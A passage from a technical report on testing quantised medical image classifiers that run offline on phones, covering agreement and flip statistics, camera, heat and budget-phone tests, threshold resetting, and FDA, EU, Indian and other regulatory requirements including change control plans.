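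The tests below start with stored pictures, which can be reused freely, and then move on to the camera and to hot or old phones. The threshold test comes last because fixing a fault found earlier can shift the model's scores.

### Agreement with the original model

The developer runs a fixed set of pictures, say 500, through the original model on a workstation and through the shipped app on each phone and backend. The app should receive the pictures as ordinary image files, because ready-made arrays of numbers would bypass its code for resizing and rotating. Cruz Romero and Maldonado Guerra took the simple precaution of comparing digital fingerprints of their input files to make sure every board had identical data.

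Testing the converted FP32 model too helps to locate a fault. If its outputs differ from the original model's, the cause is the conversion or the preprocessing. If only the INT8 model's outputs differ, the cause is quantisation. If the INT8 model's outputs match the original's on the CPU but not on the NPU, the cause is the backend.

Many apps contain several models, and each needs its own test. INT8 quantisation lowered the accuracy of Gherasim and García Sánchez's ResNet50 classifier by 0.4 points, but it lowered the scores of YOLOv8, a family of object-detection networks, by 6.1 to 7.5 points on the usual 100-point scale for finding and naming objects. Dynamic-range quantisation lowered YOLOv8's scores by at most 0.1 points. An INT8 setting that suits a skin classifier may therefore be a poor choice for a model that searches a blood smear for parasites.

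Each run's record must also show which backend ran the model, because a runtime can silently fall back to the CPU. Run time provides a second check. On Gherasim and García Sánchez's tablet, INT8 ResNet18 took 0.61 milliseconds on the NPU and at least 5.6 milliseconds on the CPU, so a run that took 6 milliseconds can't have used the NPU.

The test should compare both the scores and the predicted labels of the original and converted models. This doesn't require diagnoses, so the developer can add thousands of unlabelled clinic pictures. The set should include plenty of borderline cases, because conversion changes their labels most often, and a set of only textbook cases would make almost any conversion look safe. In Cruz Romero and Maldonado Guerra's smallest network, conversion to INT8 changed 27 of 1,000 predicted labels. The original network's average confidence was 0.42 on those 27 pictures,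 compared with 0.83 overall.

#### What zero flips means

Suppose no label changes in 500 pictures. If the true rate of flips is p, the chance of seeing none in n pictures is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% gives the highest rate that is still plausible:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 / n

If no answers change in a test, the rule of three puts the upper 95% confidence limit on the rate of changed answers at about three divided by the number of pictures. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends this rule for drug studies in which nobody had a side effect. For 500 pictures the limit is 0.6%, or up to 60 changed answers among 10,000 patients. Lowering it to 0.1% takes 3,000 pictures.

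The limit holds only for patients like those in the test set. If 25 of the 500 pictures show the disease and none of them flips, the flip rate among diseased patients could still be as high as 11%. With 250 such pictures and no flips, the limit is 1.2%, so about half of the set should show the disease even if it is rare in the clinic.

#### When some labels do flip

Flips matter most when they lean towards missed disease. McNemar's test checks for this by comparing the two kinds of flip. Here is an invented result for 250 pictures that show the disease:

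| | Shipped model flags | Shipped model misses |
|---|---|---|
| Original flags | 220 | 12 |
| Original misses | 3 | 15 |

The test ignores the 235 pictures on which the models agree. If conversion had no tendency either way, each of the 15 flips would be like a coin toss, and a split at least as uneven as 12 to 3 would happen 3.5% of the time. With more flips, a shortcut works well:

χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c)

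b and c are the two counts, and a result above 3.84 means chance would produce such a split less than 5% of the time.

McNemar's test can't detect flips that balance out. With 30 flips in each direction, the test would show no difference, although 60 patients would get a different answer. A developer should therefore report the number of flips as well as the test result.

A small test can also miss a real difference. *Leveraging Deep Learning to Address Diagnostic Challenges with Insufficient Image Data* describes an app that read 30 test strips on three phones. The app made two mistakes on a Sony phone and none on the other two. Chance alone would produce a 2 to 0 split half the time, so the result is weak evidence of how the Sony compares with the other phones.

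It is better to decide beforehand how much loss of sensitivity is acceptable. In the table, sensitivity fell from 92.8% to 89.2%, a loss of 3.6 points (95% interval about 0.6 to 6.6). A developer who had set the limit at 5 points could not yet release this version, because the true loss might exceed the limit.

### The same patients on several phones

Stored pictures don't test the camera. For that, health workers have to photograph the same patients with each phone.

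*An AI-powered smartphone application for universal and standardized reading and interpretation* is a good example of how to test for differences between phones. The researchers had pictures of the same rapid-test strips from nine phones, for three brands of COVID-19 test. They compared each phone's accuracy on a strip with the average of the other phones that had photographed it, so a faint strip counted equally against all of them. They then shuffled the phone names within each strip 3,000 times to see how large a difference chance would produce. The actual differences were not statistically significant for any brand (p = 0.11, 0.47 and 0.71). Two phones did stand out, each on one brand, but one or two would be expected to by chance in about 27 comparisons.

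A test in a clinic should also include two pictures from each phone, to show how much of the disagreement comes from the phone and how much would occur between any two shots. The order of the phones should vary, particularly for retinal pictures, because each flash narrows the pupil and a phone that always went last would get the worst view. Ordinary health workers should take the pictures in their usual rooms, including the dim ones. For three or more phones, Cochran's Q test extends McNemar's test to compare them all at once.

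Printed pictures are useful for early rounds because testers can easily photograph them under many kinds of light. But paper lacks the shine, curvature and movement of a real patient, so a good result on paper only justifies moving on to tests with patients.

The developer also has to measure how often the quality check refuses pictures, by counting the patients who still have no accepted picture after the normal number of retakes. In the rapid-test app, the user judges the picture by confirming that the strip is in focus and aligned, and the paper gives no refusal rate.

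Leaving refused pictures out of the sensitivity calculation can make the worse phone look better. Suppose 100 people with a disease are photographed on two phones. Phone A accepts pictures of 95 of them and the model flags 86, a sensitivity of 91%. Phone B accepts pictures of 75 and the model flags 70, a sensitivity of 93%. Phone B has the higher sensitivity but finds 16 fewer patients. Referring everyone with a refused picture would raise the number of patients found or referred with Phone B to 95, but would also refer about a quarter of the healthy people if their pictures are refused as often.

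### Heat, low battery and old phones

Phones have no fans, so they slow their processors when they get hot. *LLM Inference at the Edge* (2026) describes an iPhone 16 Pro that ran a language model repeatedly with one-second pauses. It lost about 27% of its speed within three rounds and 41.5% by the end, while a Samsung Galaxy S24 Ultra slowed more gently. In *Fine-Tuning a 3B-Parameter LLM on a Smartphone* (2026), training on a phone slowed to about half its starting speed, with most of the drop occurring within minutes. A test of only the first few minutes would have overstated the sustained speed by about a factor of two.

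Image networks can also heat a phone. In *Play It Cool* (2022), the processor of an Honor V30 Pro reached 80°C in under 32 seconds of continuous work and began to slow down within six minutes. The researchers kept the room at about 22°C, the battery above 70% and all other apps closed. Few clinics in the tropics can match these conditions.

All of these phones worked without a real break. Heat should matter much less for a classifier that runs for two seconds per patient, because the phone has time to cool. The apps at risk are those that analyse live video, such as the Chagas parasite detector.

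*Smart at what cost* (2021) estimates that an hour of continuous image segmentation uses 27% to 31% of a typical 4,000 mAh battery on average, and that the most power-intensive models use 81% to 96%. At the average rate, running a model for two seconds on each of 50 patients would use less than 1% of the battery. The screen and camera would probably use far more.

Heat seems to delay answers without changing them. One of Cruz Romero and Maldonado Guerra's boards reached 88 to 91°C, which made its timings less steady but didn't affect its outputs. The bigger risk is software that reacts to heat. *Sustainability Is Not Linear* (2026) suggests that assistants on phones switch to a smaller model when the phone gets hot. In a medical app, the smaller model would be a second classifier with its own errors. The developer would have to test it as thoroughly as the main model, or keep the main model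 running and accept slower answers.

#### Budget phones

Adeniyan and colleagues timed their sign-language app on five Android phones. All five ran the same FP32 file of a small model with 2.6 million parameters.

| Phone | Chip | Memory | Time per picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samsung SM-G991U1 | Snapdragon 888 | 7.4 GB | 0.41 s |
| Samsung SM-A075F | Helio G99 | 3.6 GB | 0.48 s |
| Tecno KM5 | Helio G85 | 3.7 GB | 0.72 s |
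| Infinix X6517 | Unisoc SC9863A | 3.9 GB | 1.19 s |
| Itel A663L | Unisoc SC9863A | 1.9 GB | 1.76 s |

The same network took 0.01 seconds in the researchers' reference tests, so the phones were between 39 and 168 times slower. Even the slowest phone is fast enough for a single photograph, though not for live video. Although the Infinix and the Itel have the same chip, the Itel took almost 50% longer. It has half the Infinix's memory and a different version of Android, but it isn't possible to tell from the study whether either is the reason.

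The speed of larger models varies far more between phones. In November 2026, Li and colleagues published tests of language models on four phones, from the budget Redmi 9A to the flagship OnePlus 15. With the same engine and 4-bit model, the OnePlus 15 processed input at 309 pieces of text per second and the Redmi at 3.3, a 94-fold difference. The GPU processed input 5.4 times faster than the CPU on the OnePlus 15, but 7.4 times slower on the older OnePlus 8 Pro.

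Li and colleagues tried 364 combinations of phone, model, precision, engine and processor, and 76 didn't run. Model size explained 35 of these failures. Most of the others came from crashes, running out of memory when the model should have fitted, and functions missing from the GPU's driver. Li and colleagues also gave the full specifications to Claude Opus 5.5, an AI model, and asked it to choose configurations. Its choices missed the app's requirements in a quarter of the easy and moderate cases and in 60% of the hard ones. These results suggest that specifications are a poor guide, so a developer has to test the model on the phone itself.

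Image classifiers are much smaller, so they should run out of memory less often. Adeniyan and colleagues' app used 14 to 22 megabytes on each phone. A 12-megapixel photograph takes up about 36 megabytes once decoded, so on an old phone the photograph may be a bigger memory problem than the model.

#### Timing what the user waits for

Many studies time only the network, and on only one phone. *Deep Learning Models for FAMACHA©-Based Anemia Screening in Goats* reports the sum of the average times for two networks, timed separately on one Samsung phone. It warns that the result doesn't apply to phones in general. The sum leaves out the resizing and cropping between the networks, which the user also has to wait for. Okenla, Maurice and colleagues (2026), in *Offline-First Quantized AI*, tested a maternal-health assistant on one phone with 6 gigabytes of memory, and half of the answers took longer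 than 14.3 seconds.

According to *A Note on Latency Variability of Deep Neural Networks for Mobile Inference* (2020), the number of apps open in the background hardly affects the speed of an image classifier, but other work by the same app can slow it a lot. The test should therefore run with the camera preview on and measure the time from pressing the shutter to seeing the message. The results should include the slowest runs as well as the average.

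A reasonable strain test reruns the model on the 500 stored pictures using a phone that is already hot, one with a nearly empty battery and power saving on, and the oldest phone with its storage almost full. The scores should match those from the agreement test. If the phone can't finish, the app should show an error instead of a diagnosis.

### Setting the threshold again

A threshold chosen for the original model may not suit the shipped model's scores. The developer should choose it again using pictures taken on the target phones and scored by the shipped app, and check which message the app gives when a score is exactly on the threshold.

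Confirming the threshold requires images from new patients, because a threshold tuned to one set of images usually does a little worse on the next. Testing it on the first set therefore overstates the tool's accuracy.

Suppose the tool flags 184 of 200 new patients who have the disease, a sensitivity of 92%. The 95% interval runs from 87% to 95%. If health workers had used each of five phones to photograph a different 40 of these patients, and the tool had flagged 37 of the 40 on one phone, the interval for that phone would run from 80% to 97%, which is too wide to show that the tool is safe on it. Photographing all 200 patients with all five phones gives each phone the narrower interval and allows paired comparisons between phones. This takes five times as many photographs but no more patients, which helps because patients with confirmed disease are usually scarce.

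Pairing doesn't help compare skin types, because each patient has only one. The most important figure is the sensitivity in the worst-served group. With 100 diseased patients in a group and a sensitivity of 90%, the confidence interval runs from 83% to 94%, so testing six skin types this precisely would take 600 patients with the disease. Few developers will find that many for a rare condition. They can merge neighbouring groups, or release the tool only for the groups they have tested.

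One threshold for all approved phones is simpler than separate ones. Separate thresholds could help phones that raise more false alarms, and false melanoma alarms varied considerably between phones in the British skin study. But each extra threshold needs its own set of confirmed cases, and a system update that changes the camera could make it invalid. The developer can set a single threshold so that the worst phone still reaches the required sensitivity, and accept some extra false alarms on the rest. If there are too many false alarms, dropping the worst phone is probably less work than maintaining a threshold for it.

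### What the published standards cover

Several guidelines cover what a study of medical AI should report. The one closest to this task is *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (Sounderajah, Guni and Liu, 2025), which more than 240 experts and other stakeholders helped to shape. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* reviews several others, and *Performance of Commercial Deep Learning-Based Radiation Dose Optimization Software in Pediatric Radiology* lists many of the items in CLAIM, a checklist for medical imaging. *mUzima Mobile Electronic Health Record (EHR) System* lists the 16 items of mERA, a guideline for mobile health in general from a World Health Organization group.

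| Guideline | Written for | Items that matter for a phone |
|---|---|---|
| STARD-AI | Studies of diagnostic accuracy | Capture device, software version, preprocessing, cut-off, unclear results |
| CLAIM | AI in medical imaging | Image acquisition, preprocessing, software libraries |
| CONSORT-AI | Clinical trials of AI | Algorithm version, handling of input data, analysis of errors |
| mERA | Health projects that use mobile phones | Technology platform, data security, limits to wider use |

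*The STARD-AI (Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic accuracy-Artificial Intelligence) checklist* covers the maker and model of the device that captured the data, but has no item for the device that ran the model, or for the precision, runtime or backend. A study could satisfy every item with results from a workstation and never mention that patients will get an INT8 version. Developers can report the missing facts under two existing items. One covers variability in accuracy, where they can report each phone separately, and the other covers whether the outputs are stored and open to audit.

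*Vision–language foundation models for multimodal medical image understanding and report generation* is closer to what an offline tool needs. It recommends reporting accuracy for each type of device, along with the hardware, software version, memory use and delay. But this is one review's advice, and journals are less likely to enforce it than a checklist they have adopted.

MLPerf Inference, a widely used set of engineering benchmarks, measures speed and accuracy on many kinds of hardware, but Cruz Romero and Maldonado Guerra point out that it doesn't report whether the outputs are identical. A phone could pass while giving a different set of patients the wrong answer. Li and colleagues' method for measuring speed is worth copying. They started each run with a cool battery, unplugged the phone, put it in airplane mode, did one warm-up and repeated the measurement three times. A clinical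 test would then add a hot phone and a running camera, which this method deliberately leaves out.

### Many phones or a short approved list

The Facebook app runs on more than 10,000 models of phone and tablet, according to Li and colleagues, and no developer of a medical app can test that many. Testing with stored pictures takes much less time than photographing patients, however. On the slowest phone in the table above, a small network would need about 15 minutes to process 500 stored pictures, and it can run unattended. Photographing 200 patients twice on each of five phones takes 2,000 pictures, or about 33 hours at a minute each. With 50 phones, each patient would have to be photographed 100 times.

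A developer can reduce the work of testing the chips by running an INT8 model only on the CPU, with the same runtime code on every phone. *Deep Learning for Snake Species Identification to Support Snakebite Treatment* uses the CPU partly because GPU support varies widely between phones. The app can also run a few dozen stored reference pictures during installation, and start only if the scores are correct. These two measures make arithmetic errors on an untested phone a fairly small worry. The app cannot check an unfamiliar camera this way, so the camera is the main reason to restrict a tool to approved phones.

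Medios is the most restricted, with one camera and a known phone. A health service could do something similar by approving two or three cheap phones and supplying them to its staff. It would have to buy the phones, and staff would have to carry a second one or give up their own. But with so few types of phone, it could test each type properly and keep spares. An app that anyone can download avoids the cost of the phones and reaches many more people, including some whose cameras nobody has tested.

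As a compromise, the app could read the phone's model name and give a diagnosis only on tested models. On other phones, it could still store the pictures for a specialist to see later. Many health workers, most likely those with the cheapest phones, would get no diagnosis from the app at first, so the developer should test their phones before the latest flagships.

An approved list also goes out of date, so each entry should name the phone, its Android or iOS version, and the app version. When either version changes, the developer can start by testing with the reference pictures and a colour card, and test more patients only if there is a visible change. When a phone goes off sale, its replacement needs the full capture test, even if it has nearly the same name.

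## What do regulators require, and does it fit a phone that is rarely online?

Whether software counts as a medical device depends mainly on what its maker intends it to do. A program that sorts skin photographs for a dermatology course is teaching material, but it becomes a medical device if its maker offers it to health workers to help them decide whom to refer, whether the model runs on a server or on a phone. The maker then has duties before release, such as testing, and afterwards, such as reporting harm and fixing faults. The duties before release suit offline phones well enough, but the later ones are harder to meet because the maker may not know how the app is performing and may be unable to send fixes to a phone that is rarely online.

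### When an app counts as a medical device

Diagnosis is a medical purpose under all five sets of rules below.

| Place | Main rules | Who checks a diagnostic image app before sale |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act | The FDA, in most cases |
| European Union | Medical Device Regulation (MDR) | A notified body, an independent assessor that a member state has authorised |
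| Great Britain | Medical Devices Regulations 2002 | An approved body, or the maker alone for the lowest risk class |
| India | Medical Devices Rules 2017 | A state or central licensing authority |
| Brazil | Resolutions 657/2022 (software) and 751/2022 (risk classes) | The health regulator, Anvisa, with a fuller review for the two higher classes |

In the United States, Congress exempted some software that helps clinicians make decisions from regulation as a medical device, but not software that analyses medical images. An app that classifies a retinal photograph is therefore a device even if a doctor makes the final decision. Under the EU's rules, software that informs a diagnosis belongs at least in class IIa, the second-lowest risk class, so its maker can't just declare that it complies. Brazil has a similar rule, and an app like Okita and colleagues' leishmaniasis tool would need to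 go through Anvisa, the health regulator, before its makers could offer it outside research.

Great Britain's rules derive from older EU law, which puts some diagnostic software in the lowest class. For a transitional period, Great Britain also accepts devices with EU approval. Northern Ireland follows the EU rules.

India brought software under its device law in February 2020, according to Conventus Law. The regulator, the Central Drugs Standard Control Organization (CDSCO), issued its final guidance on software on 21 July 2026, according to National Law Review's *From Code to Compliance* (2026). CDSCO's *Guidance Document on Medical Device Software* (2026) covers mobile apps and gives AI tools for triaging cancer lesions as an example.

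India's risk classes run from A (low) to D (high). For standalone software, the class depends on how serious the patient's condition is and how directly the output guides care. Software that sorts patients for further tests is in class B if their condition is serious and class C if it is critical. The regulator, CDSCO, may treat a serious condition as critical if people without clinical training use the software without specialist support. An offline app could therefore be in a higher class in a village than in an eye clinic.

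None of these authorities regulates a phone as a medical device just because it can run a medical app. FDA policy doesn't treat phone makers or app stores as device manufacturers on that basis. A phone company can therefore release an update that changes how the camera processes pictures without asking a device regulator, and the app's maker has to deal with the consequences.

Large image-and-text models such as MedGemma are harder for regulators to classify because one model can both draft a letter and interpret a scan. The FDA and the MHRA, Britain's device regulator, were still discussing frameworks for such products in October 2026, according to RAPS's *FDA, MHRA officials eye streamlined frameworks for regulating genAI*. A developer who builds a skin-screening app on MedGemma is still making a medical device, whatever purpose Google intended for the model.

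### Testing the version and the phones that people will use

Guidance from India's regulator, CDSCO, is unusually helpful on compressed models, though it doesn't mention quantisation in this context. CDSCO asks for evidence that the maker validated the software as used in the finished device. If the tested version differs, the maker must describe the differences and assess their effect on safety and effectiveness. A developer who tested an FP32 model on a workstation but shipped an INT8 version would have to explain the conversion and show how it affected the results.

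CDSCO also expects testing to cover all the hardware configurations and, where applicable, operating systems named in the labelling. A maker can test three named phones, but not the thousands of models that a label such as "Android 12 or later" would cover.

The MDR and CDSCO's guidance both require makers to set minimum hardware requirements and to design mobile software for the screens and lighting its users will have. For a medical camera app, minimum hardware requirements aren't enough, because two phones that meet the same specification can still process colour differently.

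FDA guidance also calls for test images that are independent of the training and tuning images and generally come from several other sites. This would rule out some common shortcuts. The Bangalore study of Medios, for example, tested the software on patients from one hospital that had already supplied images for tuning it.

In January 2025 the FDA published draft guidance covering AI devices from design to monitoring after sale. Hogan Lovells' *AI as health care* lists the draft's main expectations as a clear description of the model, tests on representative patient groups, early attention to bias, and monitoring for problems such as drift. The final version is on the "B-list" of an FDA agenda, meaning the agency intends to publish it if resources allow. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that the agency again included AI among its guidance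 priorities for the 2027 fiscal year. FDA guidance is a recommendation even when final, but a maker who ignores it should expect questions during review.

CDSCO also requires makers to disclose the make-up of their training, validation and test data, including where the patients came from. A maker that developed its model abroad must explain why the results apply to Indian clinics. Makers disclose this information to the regulator, so a hospital outside India may still be unable to get it, as happened to Sam and colleagues in Liberia.

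### When a new version needs a new review

In the United States, a maker needs new FDA authorisation for a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. The maker first decides whether a change meets that test and records the decision. There is no general rule for newly quantised models. If the quantised model produces identical scores on a large and varied set of pictures, the maker has a good case for documenting the change without a new application. If 4% of answers change, the case is weak, even if average accuracy stays the same, because some of those patients may have the disease.

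India uses a similar test but always involves the regulator:

| Change | United States | India |
|---|---|---|
| A re-quantised model that could significantly affect accuracy | New application, unless an authorised change plan covers it | Approval needed |
| Support for a new phone that could significantly affect accuracy | New application, unless an authorised change plan covers it | Approval needed |
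| A bug fix or security patch that doesn't affect safety or performance | Maker documents it | Maker notifies the regulator |

CDSCO also lists "performance re-tuning within validated ranges" as a minor change. A developer might argue that this includes re-quantisation. That seems reasonable only if the earlier tests already covered the re-quantised file's behaviour, for example by setting a limit on how many answers could change, which the file meets.

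In the EU, the maker must inform its notified body of substantial changes, and the notified body assesses them. The MDR's rules for identifying products are a clue to which changes matter. Software needs a new device identifier if a change affects its original performance, its safety or the interpretation of its data, and the examples include modified algorithms and a modified operating platform. A re-quantised model or a new phone operating system could therefore need a new identifier, though a change that doesn't affect the results might not.

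### A change control plan for a re-quantised model

A maker who expects to change a model can ask the FDA to approve the changes in advance. The FDA proposed this in 2019, with a phone app for skin lesions as one example. According to MobiHealthNews' *FDA takes first steps toward new guidance for adaptive medical AI*, the app's maker would not have needed a new approval to add smartphone cameras. Covington's *FDA Outlines Proposed Framework for Regulating Artificial Intelligence Software* (2019) explains that the maker could also have used data from the app to improve the algorithm without another review.

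In December 2022, Congress gave a legal basis to predetermined change control plans, which the FDA authorises together with the device. The current guidance is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025). The December 2024 version describes each part of a plan in detail.

Suppose a company sells a retinal app with an INT8 model and discovers that some layers clip their activations because the calibration images included too few dark pictures. It wants to redo the quantisation with better images, without retraining the network. An authorised plan for this change would have three parts.

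#### Description of Modifications

This part lists the specific changes the maker intends to make. The FDA recommends a limited number of changes that the maker can test, so "improve the model" would be too vague. The maker could write, for example, that it will recalculate the activation ranges from new calibration images and keep the network's trained weights, its purpose and the supported phones the same.

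The company would also state how often it expects to make the change, whether software or a person will carry it out, and whether all phones will get the same version. Some phones have NPUs that need separately compiled models, so one planned change could produce several model files. The plan should name them all.

#### Modification Protocol

This part explains how the company will make the change, test it and release it. It has four components:

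1. **Data management.** The company describes how it will collect, label and store new images. It must keep the calibration images out of the test set, since they help to determine the model.
2. **Re-training practices.** The network doesn't learn anything new here, but the company should still identify which processing steps can change, including the conversion software and its settings.
3. **Performance evaluation.** The company sets the pass mark before it sees the results, and compares the new version with both the originally authorised one and the latest one.
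4. **Update procedures.** The company explains how it will deliver the update, tell users about it, revise the instructions and monitor the results.

The double comparison in the third component prevents gradual decline. Suppose the company allows a loss of at most three points of sensitivity. The original model scores 92%, the first re-quantised version 90% and the second 88%. The second version is only two points below the one it replaces, but four points below the original, so it fails. (A real test would also have to allow for sampling error.)

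If a new version fails and the company can't trace the failure to something outside the plan, the company must record the result and not release the change. I would add a limit on prediction flips among diseased patients to the company's pass mark, because the FDA's examples rely on average performance.

The update procedures are the hardest component to write for offline phones. The FDA asks how the maker will handle users who still have an older version, how it will track misdiagnoses that don't qualify as adverse events, and whether it can return devices to a previous version. For a phone that connects twice a year, the maker may have to rely on visits from a supervisor.

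#### Impact Assessment

This part sets out the benefits and risks of each change, compared with the device the FDA first authorised. For the retinal app, the benefit would be fewer clipped values in dark pictures. The risks would include more missed disease, worse results for some patient groups, and different behaviour on one phone's NPU.

The company must also assess the combined effect of its planned changes. For example, if the plan covers both re-quantisation and new phones, a re-quantised model that passes on the old phones might do worse with pictures from a new one.

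#### What a plan can and can't cover

None of the FDA's six worked examples covers re-quantisation, but one is close to the problem of supporting new phones. In it, a maker of skin-lesion software has a plan to add smartphones whose cameras meet minimum specifications. The maker tests two new phones, finds performance on them statistically equivalent to the original, updates the instructions and adds the phones without a new application. The plan doesn't cover a heat-sensing camera or a version for patients to use themselves, so either would need a new application.

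In another example, the maker retrains a model as planned but has to use a different reference standard from the one in its protocol, and the FDA would require a new application for that change. Releasing a significant change outside the plan can make the device illegal to sell, and the FDA can respond with seizure or a court order.

Phones running different versions of the app may also need different instructions, because the FDA considers it misleading to describe a change that the user's version doesn't have. A web page about the newest release would therefore be wrong for a phone two versions behind. Storing the instructions in the app avoids this, because each phone then has the instructions for its own version.

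India has a comparable document, the algorithm change protocol, which includes plans for data, testing, retraining, updates and returning to an earlier version. Unlike the American plan, it doesn't exempt the maker from submissions, and CDSCO still requires approval for major changes and notification of minor ones. This gives the regulator a fuller record, but it may make a company slower to correct a model it knows is faulty.

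### Reports, logs, security fixes and recalls

Makers must report serious harm within a fixed period, usually 30 days in the United States and 15 days in the EU, Great Britain and India, with shorter limits for some urgent cases. The period generally starts when the maker learns of the event. If a health worker's complaint takes 30 days to reach the maker, the Indian regulator might not hear of it until day 45. The period never starts if nobody discovers that the app missed a case.

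Misdiagnosis is particularly easy to overlook because the app doesn't injure anyone directly. CDSCO's guidance covers this "indirect harm", including injury from wrong or delayed information provided by software. CDSCO also expects makers to monitor error rates and drift, and to collect evidence from Indian clinics. An offline app can meet these requirements only if somebody retrieves its records and confirms some of the diagnoses. The guidance doesn't set a different standard for software that is rarely online.

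The EU's AI Act will require high-risk systems to log events automatically, and the organisations that use them to keep any logs under their control for at least six months. An app can log events offline by writing them to the phone's storage, but somebody still has to collect the logs.

Since 2023, US makers of medical devices that can connect to the internet have had to plan for security weaknesses, provide updates and list the software components in their products. These duties probably cover offline apps too, because an ordinary phone can connect even if its medical app never does. The FDA's cybersecurity guidance also asks makers to analyse likely attacks and submit the results of their security tests.

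In the US, makers must make fixes available, but clinics may not install them. CDSCO recognises the same problem and notes that makers often leave updates to the user, which it lists as a special risk of medical software. If a security fix replaces the runtime or a library that decodes images, the maker also needs to check whether the classifier's answers have changed. A maker can't assume that a fix is minor just because its purpose was security.

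CDSCO's definition of a recall includes stopping distribution and uninstalling the software from some or all devices. CDSCO requires makers to track versions so that they can reach users when something goes wrong. If the phones are offline, makers also need a list of who holds each one.

### How the EU's two laws combine

The MDR requires medical devices to be safe and to perform as claimed. The AI Act adds requirements for high-risk AI, including data quality, logging, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. An AI medical device counts as high-risk if it needs a notified body's assessment under the MDR. A diagnostic phone app in class IIa or above must therefore meet the requirements of both laws, which the notified body can check in one procedure.

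The EU delayed its rules for high-risk AI in 2026. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026) reports that the amending regulation took effect on 27 July. According to the European Parliament, the rules will apply to stand-alone systems from 2 December 2027, and to AI in products covered by EU product-safety law from 2 August 2028. Medical devices are in the second group. Until then, the MDR remains the main source of a classifier's obligations.

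A system put on the market before its deadline generally comes under the high-risk rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards. That could give makers a reason to postpone improvements, or to describe a new model as a small change. For example, it might be unclear whether a re-quantised version released in late 2028 counts as a significant change.

The overlap between the laws may shrink. A Commission proposal from December 2025 would make the device rules the primary framework for medical AI, according to Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* (2026). The proposal is separate from the July amendments, so makers can't yet treat it as law.

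### What the approvals of Medios reveal

Regulators in the EU, Singapore and India have approved Medios AI, a phone tool that runs offline. In February 2023, its maker, Remidio (2023), announced EU approval for detecting referable diabetic retinopathy, shortly after approval in Singapore. Ophthalmology Times' *Remidio receives CDSCO approval in India for Medios DR AI* (2024) dates those two approvals to 2022 and India's to October 2024. In October 2025, BioSpectrum India's *Remidio secures CE marking for dual offline ophthalmic AI devices* (2025) reported EU approval for two newer programs, for glaucoma and diabetic retinopathy, that can also run offline.

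These announcements describe the European approvals as "Class II", but the MDR divides Class II into IIa and IIb, and the class affects how closely a notified body examines the technical documents.

There is little public information about the details that matter for an offline phone. IoT M2M Council names the phone-based camera, Remidio's NM-FOP, and reports that each result takes ten seconds, but it doesn't give the supported phone models, operating systems, numerical precision or update schedule. It also mentions research on using the algorithm with desktop cameras, which raises the question of which cameras each approval covers. At that time, Medios was not on sale in the United States, although Remidio had US registration for some of its other devices.

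The version of Medios that Sam and colleagues tested in Liberia, 3.0, came out in November 2024, a month after the Indian announcement. A clinic needs the approval documents to know whether they cover that version. EU law requires a public summary of safety and clinical performance only for implants and the highest-risk class of devices, so a buyer of retinal software may have to get the details from the maker.

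### Countries with little device regulation

Some countries have no working system for reviewing medical software, or too few staff to review much of it. The World Health Organization advises regulators with limited resources to rely on assessments by other authorities. This saves time, but an approval from Singapore or the European Union doesn't show that the app works on local patients or on the phones that local clinics own. A national authority can accept the foreign technical review and ask for a small local study to check both.

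The World Health Organization's 2023 guidance on regulating AI for health recommends documentation, risk management throughout a product's life, sound data, and independent validation. It is advice to governments and developers, so its recommendations are legally binding only in countries that have adopted them into law.

A ministry, donor or hospital chain can fill part of the gap through its contracts by refusing to pay for an app without evidence for the shipped version, a list of supported phones and a commitment to provide fixes. This works only when the purchaser has leverage, and one that depends on a single supplier may accept weak terms. Contracts also don't cover free apps that health workers download on their own, but a regulator can act against those.

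### Strict rules where there is no specialist

The case for strict rules is strongest for offline tools because their failures are hard to see. A server operator might notice within a day that a bad update has halved the number of referrals. On offline phones, the same fault could last for months, and patients who were wrongly reassured wouldn't know to complain. Checks before release therefore have to catch more of the faults.

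The opposing argument is that delay also harms patients. According to a Remidio announcement carried by ThePrint, nearly 125 million people in India need yearly screening for diabetic retinopathy, and there is one ophthalmologist per 100,000 patients. If that means one per 100,000 people, India has about 14,000 ophthalmologists, and each would have to screen about 9,000 people with diabetes a year, or 36 every working day, on top of surgery and other care. The figures come from a company that sells a screening product, but the shortage is plausible.

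Remidio's head of regulatory affairs called the Indian approval process "challenging", according to Practical Patient Care. Medios launched in 2018 and got Indian approval six years later. Regulation may not account for all six years, because software came under Indian device law only in 2020 and clinics were already using Medios in studies. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce warns in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) that a poorly designed framework could delay patients' access and discourage investment. This is weak evidence about retinal apps in rural India, because the Chamber represents device makers and its comments concern generative AI in the United States.

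As a rough example, suppose 1,000 people in a district have a treatable eye disease, and existing services find 50 of them each year. An app with 80% sensitivity that reached half of the 1,000 would flag 400 in a year. Waiting a year for a stricter review would therefore mean about 350 fewer people flagged. If the review raised the app's sensitivity to 90%, the app would flag 50 more people a year, so it would take seven years to make up for the delay.

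The result changes if the review catches a broken app. An app with 20% sensitivity, perhaps because of a conversion fault, would flag only 100 of the 500 and wrongly reassure 400. Making patients wait for a review is therefore justified mainly when the review has a good chance of stopping a seriously faulty app, rather than making small improvements to one that already works. The calculation leaves out false alarms and people who are flagged but never treated.

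Testing the shipped app with stored pictures on a few phones takes minutes to days and would reveal many of the faults described in earlier sections. Regulators could therefore require these tests everywhere, including places without specialists. Flexibility would help most with large clinical studies and repeated applications for small changes, which take much longer. A regulator could allow a limited release on a few named phones while the maker collects more evidence, and authorise a change plan at the start so that the maker can correct the model quickly.

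## What must a health service show before relying on such a tool?

Even after a regulator approves a product, a health service has to decide whether its own staff can use it safely on its own patients. A safety argument sets out the reasons for that decision. It starts with a claim that the tool is safe enough for a stated use, breaks that claim into smaller ones, and ties each of those to evidence. Engineers call the complete document a safety case, and some standards for nuclear energy, air-traffic control and medical devices require one. Its main practical benefit is that it exposes claims that have no evidence.

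### Stating the use

The stated use has to be narrow enough to test. For example, community health workers in one district might use a named version of the leishmaniasis app, on Moto G34 phones, to help decide whether to send adults with a skin sore to a doctor.

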